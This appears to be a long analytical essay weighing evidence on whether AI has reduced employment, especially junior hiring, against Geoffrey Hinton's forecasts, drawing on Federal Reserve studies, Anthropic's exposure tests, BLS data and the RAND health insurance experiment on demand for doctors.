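The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for AI's effects in the whole workforce. Its researchers explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the number of people working in the occupations at greatest risk should fall. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that the mix of occupations had shifted with AI's arrival.

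This is good evidence against large-scale job losses so far, but the method could easily miss a fall in junior hiring. If an accounting firm replaces its 23-year-olds with 40-year-olds, it employs as many accountants as before, and the mix of occupations stays the same. People aged 22 to 25 also make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, so their shortfall in exposed occupations is at most 1.2 per cent of all employees.

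### What companies report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years. The executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. About two-thirds of that reduction would come from hiring fewer people, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

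These answers make a large effect on total employment unlikely. They are weaker evidence about beginners, because a finance director thinking of the whole payroll may not count two trainee posts that nobody advertised. A second survey of executives, in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), also found little sign of an overall fall in employment, but it found routine clerical jobs declining and relative demand for skilled technical staff rising. The clerical decline is in the direction Hinton predicts for mundane intellectual labour, but it is far smaller than he predicts.

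More and more companies, however, publicly blame AI for layoffs. On 7 January 2026, Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) warned against taking these announcements at face value. Employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 American job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, or 4.5 per cent of the total, and market and economic conditions for 245,000. The firm suspected that some companies were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when they had hired too many people. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Lichtenberg that many announcements say only that the company expects AI to cover the work in future.

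Investors don't seem to reward companies for attributing job cuts to AI. A Financial Times analysis, carried in The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026), found that shares in companies citing AI did almost 10 per cent worse than the Nasdaq index in the 30 trading days after the announcement. This weakens Oxford Economics' account of executives' motives but doesn't disprove it, because executives may still have hoped for a better reception.

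Oxford Economics also argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should be accelerating, and that it generally wasn't. This argument has the same limit as Yale's, because replacing around 1 per cent of employees, most of them beginners, would barely affect national productivity.

### Why comparing adopters with other firms doesn't settle it

Researchers have compared firms that use AI with firms that don't, and got opposite results. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell by about 9 per cent at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, tracked what 21,559 American firms spent on AI through Ramp, a payments company that employs two of the three authors. Among the heaviest spenders, entry-level headcount rose by 12 per cent after adoption.

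Firms choose whether to adopt AI. A growing company can afford both AI and recruits, while a struggling one may buy AI instead of recruiting, so adopters may hire more or less than other firms even before AI has any effect. The studies also measure adoption differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger used job advertisements, while Kharazian and colleagues used spending. Neither method captures employees' use of free chatbots at work.

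Firms may also cut hiring in anticipation, before they adopt AI, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that casts some doubt on this. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to believe it could automate more office work, but they didn't change their hiring plans.

Competition creates a further problem, because firms that adopt AI also affect the firms they are compared with. For example, two law firms might each have 100 juniors. If one adopts AI and wins clients from the other, it might grow to 110 juniors while its rival shrinks to 80. The comparison would suggest that AI greatly increased junior employment, even though the two firms together had lost ten junior jobs. If the adopter instead let juniors go and the rival hired them, the comparison would show a large loss even though the total hadn't changed.

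### What a convincing test would need

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover all employed people, be updated often, and include each person's age and occupation. Their own payroll records leave out most small firms and don't identify employers, while Tucker's official records cover much more of the workforce but lack occupations. Frank and colleagues ask for data that link workers to their employers' actual use of AI. Those data would need to show which tasks AI does and when it took them over.

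Even with better records, researchers would face the problem that firms choose whether to adopt AI. To test its effect, some firms would have to get it for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. For example, a supplier could release a new AI agent in some cities a year or two before others, choosing the cities at random. Interest rates, remote work and the supply of graduates would then affect both groups of cities equally, on average. Comparing whole cities would also count most of the juniors who moved to a local rival. The supplier would have to keep the order secret, because firms in the later cities might otherwise stop hiring in anticipation.

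It is too late to run such a test on chatbots, because most firms already use them. It could still work for more capable systems, which matter most for Hinton's forecast.

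## Why the fall in hiring did not show in unemployment

When employers hire fewer beginners, the effect on unemployment depends on what the people not hired do instead. The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. It counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, could start one, and have looked for work in the past four weeks. Everyone else without a job, including most full-time students, is outside the labour force.

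In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in their early twenties, 700 have jobs, 50 are looking for work and 250 are studying. Their unemployment rate is 50 out of 750, or 6.7 per cent. Every summer 100 students go straight into jobs, replacing 100 workers who have grown too old for the group, and 100 new students arrive. One summer, employers hire only 90 students, so employment falls by ten. If the other ten students start looking for work, the unemployment rate rises to 60 out of 750, or 8 per cent. If they stay at university, it rises only to 50 out of 740, or 6.8 per cent.

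### Fewer people entering work

Six days before Fortune reissued its article on Hinton, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, which gave evidence that something like the second case was happening. They used the Current Population Survey, which interviews the same people in several months and so records who moves into and out of work. They sorted occupations into thirds by AI exposure, using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. The most exposed third includes secretaries, customer service representatives and shop supervisors. Because the sample contains few young people in each third, they averaged the figures over twelve months.

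For workers aged 20 to 24, the share in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4 per cent in November 2022 to 15.5 per cent in September 2025. Atkinson and Yamco call this a share of employment, but it must be a share of young people rather than all workers, because the whole age group makes up only about 9 per cent of the labour force. The drop of 0.9 percentage points is a relative fall of about 5.5 per cent, less than half the 13 per cent that the Stanford payroll study had reported for a similar group. Employment in the other age and exposure groups rose or stayed roughly steady.

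A fall like this could come from layoffs, from unemployed people taking longer to find jobs, or from fewer people entering work from outside the labour force. Atkinson and Yamco checked all three and found that young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to move from a job into unemployment. The job-finding rate of unemployed people had declined, but for both age groups and at every level of exposure.

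Atkinson and Yamco found a difference between occupations among people entering the labour force, measured by how often they found work in their first month instead of becoming unemployed. For young entrants, that rate held steady only in the occupations least exposed to AI. In the most exposed occupations, it fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023, which did not match the pattern of past business cycles.

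### The most it could add to unemployment

Atkinson and Yamco also worked out the largest effect that this fall could have had on national unemployment. Suppose every young person missing from an exposed occupation were unemployed. The fall is 0.9 per cent of a group that makes up 9 per cent of the labour force:

0.009 × 0.09 = 0.00081, or about 0.08 percentage points

They round this figure, which is about 140,000 people in today's labour force, to 0.1 points. The result hardly depends on which young people the 0.9 per cent refers to. If it is a share of everyone aged 20 to 24, and seven in ten of them are in the labour force, the result is 0.12 points.

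The calculation gives an upper limit only for the decline that the survey recorded. It leaves out anyone older than 24 and the jobs that would have been added if exposed occupations had kept growing. If the 19 per cent shortfall found by Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied to the 16.4 per cent of young people in the Dallas study's most exposed occupations, and everyone affected were unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points (0.19 × 0.164 × 0.09). That is probably too high, because the gap is much smaller in national surveys and many of the people affected have other jobs. But it shows that the 0.1-point figure depends heavily on the survey's small estimate of the fall.

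### Unemployed, but not as a programmer

Some of the young people who missed out on exposed jobs are probably unemployed, but the statistics can't link them to those jobs. The Current Population Survey records unemployed people under their most recent occupation, not the one they hope to enter. In Atkinson and Yamco's example, a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer because of AI is never counted as an unemployed programmer.

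Here is what would happen to the figures if such a graduate took different paths, with a programmer who loses a job for comparison.

| What the person does | How the survey records them | Adds to the number of unemployed? | Adds to unemployed programmers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate takes a job in a café | Employed | No | No |
| Graduate starts a master's degree and doesn't look for work | Outside the labour force | No | No |
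| Graduate looks for work after a student job in a café | Unemployed café worker | Yes | No |
| Graduate looks for work and has never had a job | Unemployed, no occupation | Yes | No |
| Programmer loses a job and looks for another | Unemployed programmer | Yes | Yes |

Two of the graduates are unemployed, but neither adds to unemployment among programmers. Comparing unemployment in exposed and unexposed occupations can therefore identify people who lost exposed jobs but not people who never got one. For this reason, Atkinson and Yamco didn't use unemployed people's occupations to measure exposure.

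According to CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens found in a report from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that the employment rate of people aged 18 to 24 fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. Most of the fall showed up as higher unemployment, not as people leaving the labour force, so staying at university can't be the main reason why fewer young people have jobs. The report covers young people in all kinds of work, so it doesn't contradict the Dallas finding about exposed occupations.

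### Anthropic's two tests

Massenkoff and McCrory tested both unemployment and hiring in March 2026. They used a measure called observed exposure, which is how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks. They compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30 per cent who have no exposure. The two rates had followed similar paths since the pandemic. After ChatGPT's release, unemployment rose slightly in the exposed group relative to the unexposed group, but the increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

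They then moved the cut-off for "exposed" from the top half of workers to the top 5 per cent, looked separately at ages 22 to 25, and replaced the survey with unemployment insurance claims. None of these variations showed a clear effect, and with some cut-offs unemployment fell in the exposed group.

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their test could detect a difference in unemployment of about 1 percentage point, so finding nothing does not rule out smaller effects. Unemployment in the exposed group was about 3 per cent, so the number of unemployed people in it would have had to grow by roughly a third for the test to detect the change. A slump in office work on the scale of the Great Recession of 2007–09, when US unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, would raise the exposed group's rate from 3 to 6 per cent, which the test would easily detect. If employers laid off everyone in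 the most exposed tenth of the workforce, the exposed group's rate would rise to 43 per cent and the national rate from 4 to 13 per cent.

The fall in junior employment that Atkinson and Yamco found is far too small for this test to detect. They put it at no more than 0.08 per cent of the labour force. If it were concentrated in a quarter of workers, it would raise their unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, and only if the survey recorded every one of those young people under an exposed occupation, which it wouldn't. The unemployment result is therefore good evidence against mass layoffs of office workers by early 2026, but it is almost no evidence on whether AI had reduced junior hiring.

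To test hiring, Massenkoff and McCrory counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month, and in which kind of occupation. About 2 per cent a month started jobs in occupations with no exposure, and this rate barely changed. The rate for the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14 per cent lower than in 2022. They found no such fall among workers over 25.

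Anthropic's researchers describe the 14 per cent fall as "just barely" statistically significant, so different data for a few months could have made it non-significant. People also make mistakes when they report job changes in surveys, and some of those who didn't start jobs exposed to AI may have stayed in old jobs, taken other work or gone back to university. The technology news site TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart of job starts on 8 March because it had swapped the labels of the two groups. The result matters mainly because it agrees with the Dallas study and the payroll data, which use other measures of hiring or employment.

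### The figures at the end of 2026

Unemployment has since fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 4 December, puts the national rate at 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. The number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million.

Unemployment fell even though fewer people had jobs, because the labour force shrank. The survey behind the unemployment rate shows 123,000 fewer people in work than a year earlier and a labour force smaller by about a million. The share of adults who were working or looking for work fell from 62.5 to 61.8 per cent. If that share had stayed the same and no more people had found jobs, the unemployment rate would now be about 5.1 per cent. A lack of jobs can lower the share, but so can retirement. The Bureau notes that the share has changed little since January, so most of the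 drop came around the turn of the year. The Bureau usually updates its population estimates then, which may explain part of the drop.

The report also counts 5.5 million people in November who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed, because they hadn't looked recently or couldn't start. Adding them to the unemployed gives a rate of about 7 per cent, which is still not mass unemployment. The figures also don't suggest a wave of layoffs, since the number of people who had been unemployed for less than five weeks fell by 623,000 over the year. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, unemployment fell from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent, the lowest rate of any educational group.

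The unemployment rate for recent graduates aged 22 to 27 rose from 3.6 per cent in March 2019 to 5.6 per cent in March 2026, then eased to 5.2 per cent in the third quarter, its lowest level in more than a year. These are the latest figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as reported in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) on the local news site FingerLakes1. Most of the rise was recent, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts the increase over the three years to early 2026 at 1.6 percentage points.

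While graduate unemployment eased, underemployment, the share of employed graduates whose jobs don't usually require a degree, edged up to 42.5 per cent. A graduate who gives up looking for an office job and works in a café instead is no longer counted as unemployed but as underemployed. The New York Fed notes that such jobs aren't necessarily badly paid or unskilled, and that some people move on from them.

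Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect in the summer of 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates is usually nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when graduates enter the job market, than in the rest of the year. They found no unusual jump compared with the previous four summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

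Their result rules out one explanation for the low unemployment figures, that large numbers of graduates had recently stopped looking for work they still wanted. It doesn't cover graduates who took jobs below their qualifications, or those who went back to university, because the sample excludes anyone enrolled. If AI had already begun to reduce hiring in 2024, as some of the other data suggest, the earlier summers would include part of the effect and make 2026 look more normal.

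### Studies that find a rise

Two sets of researchers at other Federal Reserve banks did find that unemployment had worsened more for people from exposed occupations. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Cleveland Fed on 9 November, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in these occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. They were taking longer to find new jobs, but weren't leaving or losing jobs any faster.

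Slower job finding can raise unemployment without any increase in layoffs. Suppose that a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one. Unemployment is stable when the two flows are equal, which happens at a rate of

u = s ÷ (s + f)

If 1 per cent of workers lose their jobs each month and 24 per cent of unemployed people find work, the unemployment rate settles at 1/25, or 4 per cent. If the job-finding rate drops to 20 per cent, unemployment rises to 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, even though the layoff rate is unchanged. This calculation leaves out people who enter or leave the labour force, so it doesn't cover a student who never starts looking for work.

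The Richmond Fed paper *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) found a similar slowdown, which was largest among people with stable careers who are rarely out of work. Between November 2022 and September 2025, this group's monthly job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points, compared with 2 points for people who also want steady work but lose jobs more often. In the Great Recession, the rates fell by 19 and 10 points, so the recent gap between the groups is unusually wide. Since 2023, job finding has also slowed most among people from occupations highly exposed to AI.

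Borovičková and Macaluso concluded that new entrants were not the main problem, which seems to contradict the Dallas study, but the two studies measured different people. Borovičková and Macaluso followed entrants who were already unemployed, while Atkinson and Yamco, in the Dallas study, counted how many entrants found a job before becoming unemployed. A graduate hired straight from university appears only in the Dallas figures. If fewer graduates were getting jobs that way, job finding among unemployed entrants could still look fairly normal.

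In a companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculated how much each group contributed to the national decline in the rate at which people leave unemployment. Between July 2023 and March 2026, people from less exposed occupations accounted for about half of the decline. People with stable careers in highly exposed occupations accounted for at most a third, because few of the unemployed belong to this group. Even if AI caused all of this group's difficulties, most of the decline would have other causes.

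AI may not have caused the whole fall in hiring. Borovičková and Macaluso attribute the widening gap between more and less exposed workers to AI, but their measure of exposure dates from before ChatGPT and compares job tasks with AI patents. Programmers, engineers and financial analysts score high on it. Borovičková and Macaluso mention one earlier period with a similar gap, the early 2000s, and link it to the spread of personal computers. Many internet companies also collapsed in those years, so a slump in technology hiring could produce the same pattern without new technology replacing people.

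California's unemployment insurance claims are consistent with a limited effect. The California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) combines claims with AI exposure scores, and the state now updates the results every month. TechInformed reports no statewide surge in layoffs. However, claims from graduates and technology workers were still elevated in May 2026. The lab finds that the aftermath of the pandemic explains this less easily than it explains the initial rise in 2023.

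These studies are more relevant to Hinton's forecast than their small effects suggest. His forecast requires displaced workers to be unable to find other jobs, and data on junior hiring can't show whether that is happening. Longer job searches among people who lose exposed jobs are the first sign of it. But these people are still finding jobs, and the overall rise in unemployment whose causes the Richmond study examined has since partly reversed.

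### A forecast with no date

If "massive" unemployment means 10 per cent, the level reached after the Great Recession, about ten million more Americans would be unemployed than in November 2026. The upper limit in the Dallas study was 140,000.

*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models three outcomes. In one, AI eventually reduces employment by 23 per cent, with half of the loss in the first five years. At today's level of employment, that half would be about 19 million jobs, or nearly four million a year. By comparison, employment fell by 123,000 in the year to November 2026. If this outcome is on its way, its first five years have hardly begun. In another outcome, AI keeps improving without limit and employment barely changes.

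The lack of a rise in unemployment by early 2026 counts against Hinton's forecast only to the extent that he expected one by then. Someone who saw an 80 per cent chance of mass unemployment, spread evenly over the ten years from 2025 to 2034, would put 8 points on each year. Each year without it removes that year's 8 points, so the chance that it will come at all falls to 72 out of 92, or 78 per cent, by January 2026, and to 64 out of 84, or 76 per cent, by the end of 2026. Someone who had put 60 of the 80 points on 2025 and 2026 would have to drop to 20 out of 40, or 50 per cent, by the end of 2026.

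Hinton's forecast for 2026 was about what AI would be able to do, not about unemployment, so low unemployment should make it only slightly less believable. The lack of a date for any rise in unemployment also limits how much a small fall in junior hiring supports his view, because such a fall would fit much milder forecasts just as well.

If workers lost their jobs on the scale he expects, the rise in unemployment would be hard to miss. A 22-year-old can stay at university through a bad year, but most 45-year-olds with a mortgage would look for work at once, and the survey would record the occupation they had lost. So far, few people are losing their jobs. In the example above, job finding had slowed to 20 per cent a month and unemployment was 4.8 per cent. If the share of workers losing their jobs each month then doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, unemployment would rise to 9.1 per cent.

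## Demand for healthcare and the number of health jobs

Hinton predicts that doctors will keep their jobs because he thinks there is "almost no limit" to the demand for healthcare. In Fortune, Burleigh quoted him as saying that patients always want more "if" it costs them nothing, but The Singju Post's transcript has no "if".

With the "if", Hinton's claim applies only to free care, so it leaves out anyone who has to pay part of a doctor's bill, as most Americans do. Without it, he is saying that care is free. That is roughly true for someone seeing a doctor in Canada or Britain, although the government still has to pay the doctor. Either way, his forecast for doctors' jobs depends on how much care people want when it costs them nothing, which an American experiment measured in the 1970s.

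### What people used when care was free

Comparing people with good and bad insurance is a poor way to measure demand, because people who expect to need a lot of care choose better insurance. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, avoided this problem by assigning families to insurance plans largely at random. *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care* (Manning, Newhouse and colleagues, 1987) reported the results for 5,809 people in six places, whom RAND insured for three or five years.

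In the four main types of plan, patients paid nothing, 25 per cent, 50 per cent or 95 per cent of their medical bills. RAND capped each family's yearly payments at 5, 10 or 15 per cent of its income, up to a maximum of $1,000. It also gave families a lump sum so that nobody lost money by taking part.

| Patients' share of the bill | Visits per person per year | People who used any care in a year | Spending per person per year (1984 dollars) |
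|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.55 | 87% | 749 |
| 25% | 3.33 | 79% | 634 |
| 50% | 3.03 | 77% | 674 |
| 95% | 2.73 | 68% | 518 |

The spending figure for the 50 per cent plan looks too high because one patient's care cost $148,000 in a single year, which raised the average by $106.

People with free care made two-thirds more visits than those who paid 95 per cent of the cost, and their care cost 45 per cent more. Price clearly mattered, but even when care was free, people wanted a fairly small amount of it. They averaged four or five visits a year, and 13 per cent of them used no care at all. Five times as many visits would be about 23 a year, or one every 16 days.

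### From the experiment to jobs

Manning and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of demand of 0.1 to 0.2, and economists have generally used 0.2 since. Under the elasticity rule with a value of 0.2, if doctors worked five times as fast, there would be work for only 28 of every 100.

The figure of 0.2 is less certain than its fame suggests. Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2012), in *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*, complain that economists treat it with a reverence that belongs to "universal constants like π". It is hard to estimate because the plans had no single price. A family paying 25 per cent of its bills paid nothing after reaching its limit on spending, so it might have put off treatment until then, or used more because it expected to reach the limit. RAND's researchers grouped the bills into episodes of illness, assumed that people respond to the price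 at the time of treatment, and used data only from periods when families were well short of their limits. Aron-Dine and colleagues tried several simpler methods and got elasticities from 0.04 to 0.6.

Here is what those values imply for jobs if doctors' pay is the whole cost of care:

| Elasticity | Jobs left if doctors work twice as fast | Jobs left if doctors work five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
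| 0.04 | 51% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 76% | 53% |
| 1 (implied by Hinton's example) | 100% | 100% |

Even under the highest estimate, nearly half of doctors would lose their jobs after a fivefold speed-up. The true elasticity could also be lower than the experiment suggests. For example, people who paid 95 per cent of their bills had less reason to send in claims, so RAND missed some of the care they used.

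The experiment measured how patients respond to what they pay out of pocket, which may not fall when doctors become cheaper. A patient who pays a tenth of each bill pays less when the bill shrinks, but one who pays a flat $20 per visit, or nothing, does not. Patients with free care would have no new reason to see a doctor, and the rule would then leave 20 of every 100 doctors, the same share as for Hinton's niece and her colleagues who answer letters. Fortune's "if" therefore describes the situation in which cheaper care does least to protect doctors' jobs, and demand would have to grow for some other reason to protect them.

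### Why demand might grow anyway

Demand for healthcare has grown for other reasons before. Between 1950 and 1984, American spending on medical care rose sevenfold after inflation, while the share that patients paid themselves fell from 66 to 28 per cent. Based on the experiment, Manning and colleagues estimated that this fall could have multiplied spending by about 1.5. Real incomes roughly tripled, but with an income elasticity of at most 0.2, that would have multiplied spending by at most about 1.25. Together, the two factors explain less than a doubling.

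Manning and colleagues attributed most of the remaining growth to new treatments. In 1950, people with kidney failure soon died. By the 1980s, doctors could keep them alive with dialysis or a transplant. Lower prices couldn't have increased the use of dialysis in 1950, because hospitals didn't offer it. An elasticity measures only how much more people use existing care when its price falls. This history supports Hinton better than the experiment does. If AI helps researchers find treatments for diseases that are untreatable today, people will want care that nobody can currently buy. Whether that creates jobs depends on the treatment. Dialysis patients need nursing care for years, but a pill that prevented kidney failure would leave much less work for dialysis nurses.

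Rising incomes may matter more than the experiment could show. Among people with free care, treating the richest third cost only slightly more than treating the poorest third, $809 a year against $788. But a richer country can also pay for more research and more generous insurance, and the experiment couldn't measure how much this spending leads to new treatments. Manning and colleagues noted that medical spending had risen for decades in most countries, despite very different health systems, so people might have been willing to pay for much of the increase.

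Population ageing increases the number of patients at any given price. RAND did not enrol anyone aged 62 or over, so its results leave out the people who tend to need the most care. Even among younger participants with free care, treating an adult cost about three times as much as treating a child. An ageing country will need more care whether or not AI makes doctors faster, and this extra demand could offset some of the jobs lost to higher productivity.

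Some people also go without care they need because of its price. Brook, Keeler and colleagues (2006) report in *The Health Insurance Experiment* that in a given year, 28 per cent of adults with free care sought help for short-term conditions that doctors can treat very effectively, compared with 19 per cent of those who paid part of the bill. Among the poorest patients with high blood pressure, free care lowered it enough to cut their expected death rate by about 10 per cent. Cheaper care would meet some of these needs. But the 45 per cent difference in spending between the free and 95 per cent plans already includes the extra care such patients would use, and it is far smaller than Hinton's fivefold increase.

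### Waiting lists

In some health systems, the supply of care limits how much people get. England's National Health Service charges nothing for most treatment, and patients often wait months for a planned operation.

How long such a backlog would keep faster doctors busy depends on how much faster they become. Suppose 100 patients a week need a certain operation, surgeons can do 80 a week, and 1,000 people are already waiting.

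| Surgeons' speed | Operations per week | Time to clear the list | Surgeons needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80 | Never; it grows by 20 a week | All of them |
| 1.25 times | 100 | Never; it stays at 1,000 | All of them |
| 1.5 times | 120 | 50 weeks | 83% |
| 5 times | 400 | Just over 3 weeks | 25% |

A waiting list can provide enough work to preserve every job if AI makes doctors modestly faster, but doctors working five times as fast would clear the list within a month. Hinton's argument is therefore strongest if AI improves doctors' productivity much less than he assumes.

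The RAND experiment offers little evidence that shorter waits would also attract people who don't currently seek care. Patients in Fitchburg, Massachusetts, waited about 25 days for a non-urgent appointment, compared with four in Seattle, and the town had the fewest doctors per person of the six places studied. Yet participants there had the second-highest spending. Manning and colleagues suggest that some of them went to hospitals and emergency rooms instead of waiting. Six places are too few to establish whether shorter waits would increase demand.

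### Time, benefit and budgets

Free care still takes up patients' time. Brook and colleagues found that people who paid part of their bills had to restrict their normal activities on fewer days than people with free care, a measure that included time spent seeking care. AI could reduce this burden, for example by sparing patients a trip to a clinic, but few people would want an appointment every fortnight even if it were convenient.

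More care doesn't necessarily make people healthier. The extra care in the free plan didn't significantly improve the average participant's health, although it helped some poor and sick patients. Reviewers also judged 23 per cent of hospital stays inappropriate, whether or not patients had to pay. Insurers and governments therefore have good reason to refuse to pay for five times as much care. But charging patients is a crude way to prevent waste, because it reduced effective and ineffective care by about the same proportion.

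RAND also tested what happens when the provider has a reason to limit care. It assigned some people in Seattle to a health cooperative that received a fixed monthly fee for each member, so it earned nothing extra by treating them more. Patients paid nothing, as in the free plan. The cooperative's members had 39 per cent fewer hospital admissions than people with free care from ordinary doctors, and their care cost 28 per cent less. The average member was no less healthy, though members who were both poor and sick had more serious symptoms and spent more days in bed. The amount of care patients received therefore depended on how the provider was paid as well as on how much free care they wanted.

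When a government or insurer pays for healthcare, the number of jobs depends on its budget. Suppose a government spends 100 million a year on 1,000 doctors, each paid 100,000, and AI makes them five times as fast. If it keeps spending 100 million, all 1,000 keep their jobs and patients get five times as much care, as Hinton hopes. If it decides that three times as much care is enough, it needs only 600 doctors and saves 40 million. Hinton's "same price" therefore depends on the government or insurer spending every saving on more care from doctors.

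### Health jobs in 2025 and 2026

Health employment has grown much faster than employment as a whole. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the United States had 18.59 million health care jobs in October 2026, 377,000 more than a year earlier. That is growth of 2.1 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for all jobs.

Health care's share of job growth depends heavily on the period chosen. It was 43 per cent from October 2025 to October 2026, but 65 per cent in the year to September 2026, when health care added an average of 31,000 jobs a month out of 48,000. The second share is higher because that period's total growth was reduced by a fall in employment of 140,000 in October 2025. In that month, 162,000 federal employees officially left under a government resignation programme, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site.

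Bureau of Labor Statistics figures published in December 2025 showed the US economy adding 499,000 jobs between January and November. Private education and health services added 630,000, more than the total, because all other industries together lost 131,000. The category includes private schools and social assistance, and the Bureau has since revised its figures, but health care was clearly growing while much of the economy wasn't. The Bureau reported at the time that total employment had changed little since April. In December, the month before Fortune reissued its article on Hinton, employers added 50,000 jobs, and the Bureau named health care among the industries still growing.

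Growth in health jobs may have slowed since. Health care added an average of 31,000 jobs a month in the year to September 2026, compared with the 39,000 that the trade publication HealthLeaders reported for late 2025, though revisions could explain part of the difference. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that health care added only 17,000 jobs in November 2026, while total employment fell by 6,000. One weak month is weak evidence of a slowdown, especially after a gain of 42,000 in October. Monthly figures are also revised, and *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the Bureau cut its estimates of total job growth for September and October by 78,000.

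The October report also makes it possible to compare types of health provider with industries that do a lot of office work:

| Industry | Jobs in October 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Home health care | 1.90 million | +4.4% |
| Hospitals | 5.82 million | +2.2% |
| Nursing and residential care | 3.50 million | +1.5% |
| Doctors' offices | 3.06 million | +0.9% |
| Medical laboratories | 0.31 million | −1.0% |
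| Management and technical consulting | 1.91 million | +2.5% |
| Legal services | 1.25 million | +1.9% |
| Computer systems design | 2.35 million | −1.1% |
| Insurance | 2.92 million | −3.0% |
| Business support, including call centres | 0.62 million | −3.3% |

The industry that includes call centres shrank, as Hinton would expect. But consulting grew faster than health care, and legal services grew almost as fast, although Hinton thinks paralegals will soon be unnecessary. Law firms may have hired lawyers while cutting paralegals, and a single year proves little about any industry. Still, jobs grew in other industries too, whereas Fortune's version would lead readers to expect growth only in health care.

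### Why growth is not protection

Growth in health jobs roughly equals growth in the amount of care minus growth in workers' productivity. If patients use 2 per cent more care and workers are no more productive, jobs grow by 2 per cent. If patients use 5 per cent more care and AI makes workers 3 per cent more productive, jobs also grow by about 2 per cent. Only the second case would support Hinton's argument, but both would look the same in employment figures.

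The pattern of growth fits ageing better than it fits a response to AI. Home health care, which serves many older people, has 10 per cent of health jobs but accounted for 21 per cent of the growth in health jobs over the year. Its aides are among the workers least exposed to AI, so growth in their jobs is not evidence that demand rises when AI makes workers faster. Employment in doctors' offices, which are closer to Hinton's example, grew less than half as fast as in health care overall. Even that growth could have come from older patients, better insurance or more generous public funding.

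Public funding can also fall. In July 2025, Congress passed a law cutting federal spending on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The law gave most states until January 2027 to impose one of its main changes, a work requirement for many adults. Employment figures up to November 2026 are therefore too early to show most of the law's effect.

The RAND results give a rough idea of how losing insurance could affect health jobs. People who paid 95 per cent of their bills used 31 per cent less care than people with free care. If 3 per cent of Americans lost their insurance, and they had been using an average amount of care and cut it by 31 per cent, total use would fall by about 0.9 per cent. If jobs fell by the same proportion, health care would lose about 170,000, or five to six months of growth at the recent rate. The loss could be larger, because uninsured people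 have no annual limit on what they pay, or smaller if states and charities covered some of the cost.

AI would play no part in that calculation, and a doctor might lose a job even if no machine could do the work. The effects of AI and budget cuts could also be hard to separate. A hospital that loses Medicaid income has more reason to buy software that lets fewer people do the same work, and its managers might then blame AI for job cuts that began with the lost income.

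## Which healthcare jobs AI can do

Hospitals employ people to read scans, send out bills and help patients out of bed, and AI can do much more of the work in some of these jobs than in others. We can therefore infer little about any one job from growth in health employment. The longest record is for radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, and it starts with a forecast by Hinton.

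### The radiology forecast

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years, or ten at most, AI would be better than radiologists at the same tasks, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls no pushback from the other AI researchers on stage.

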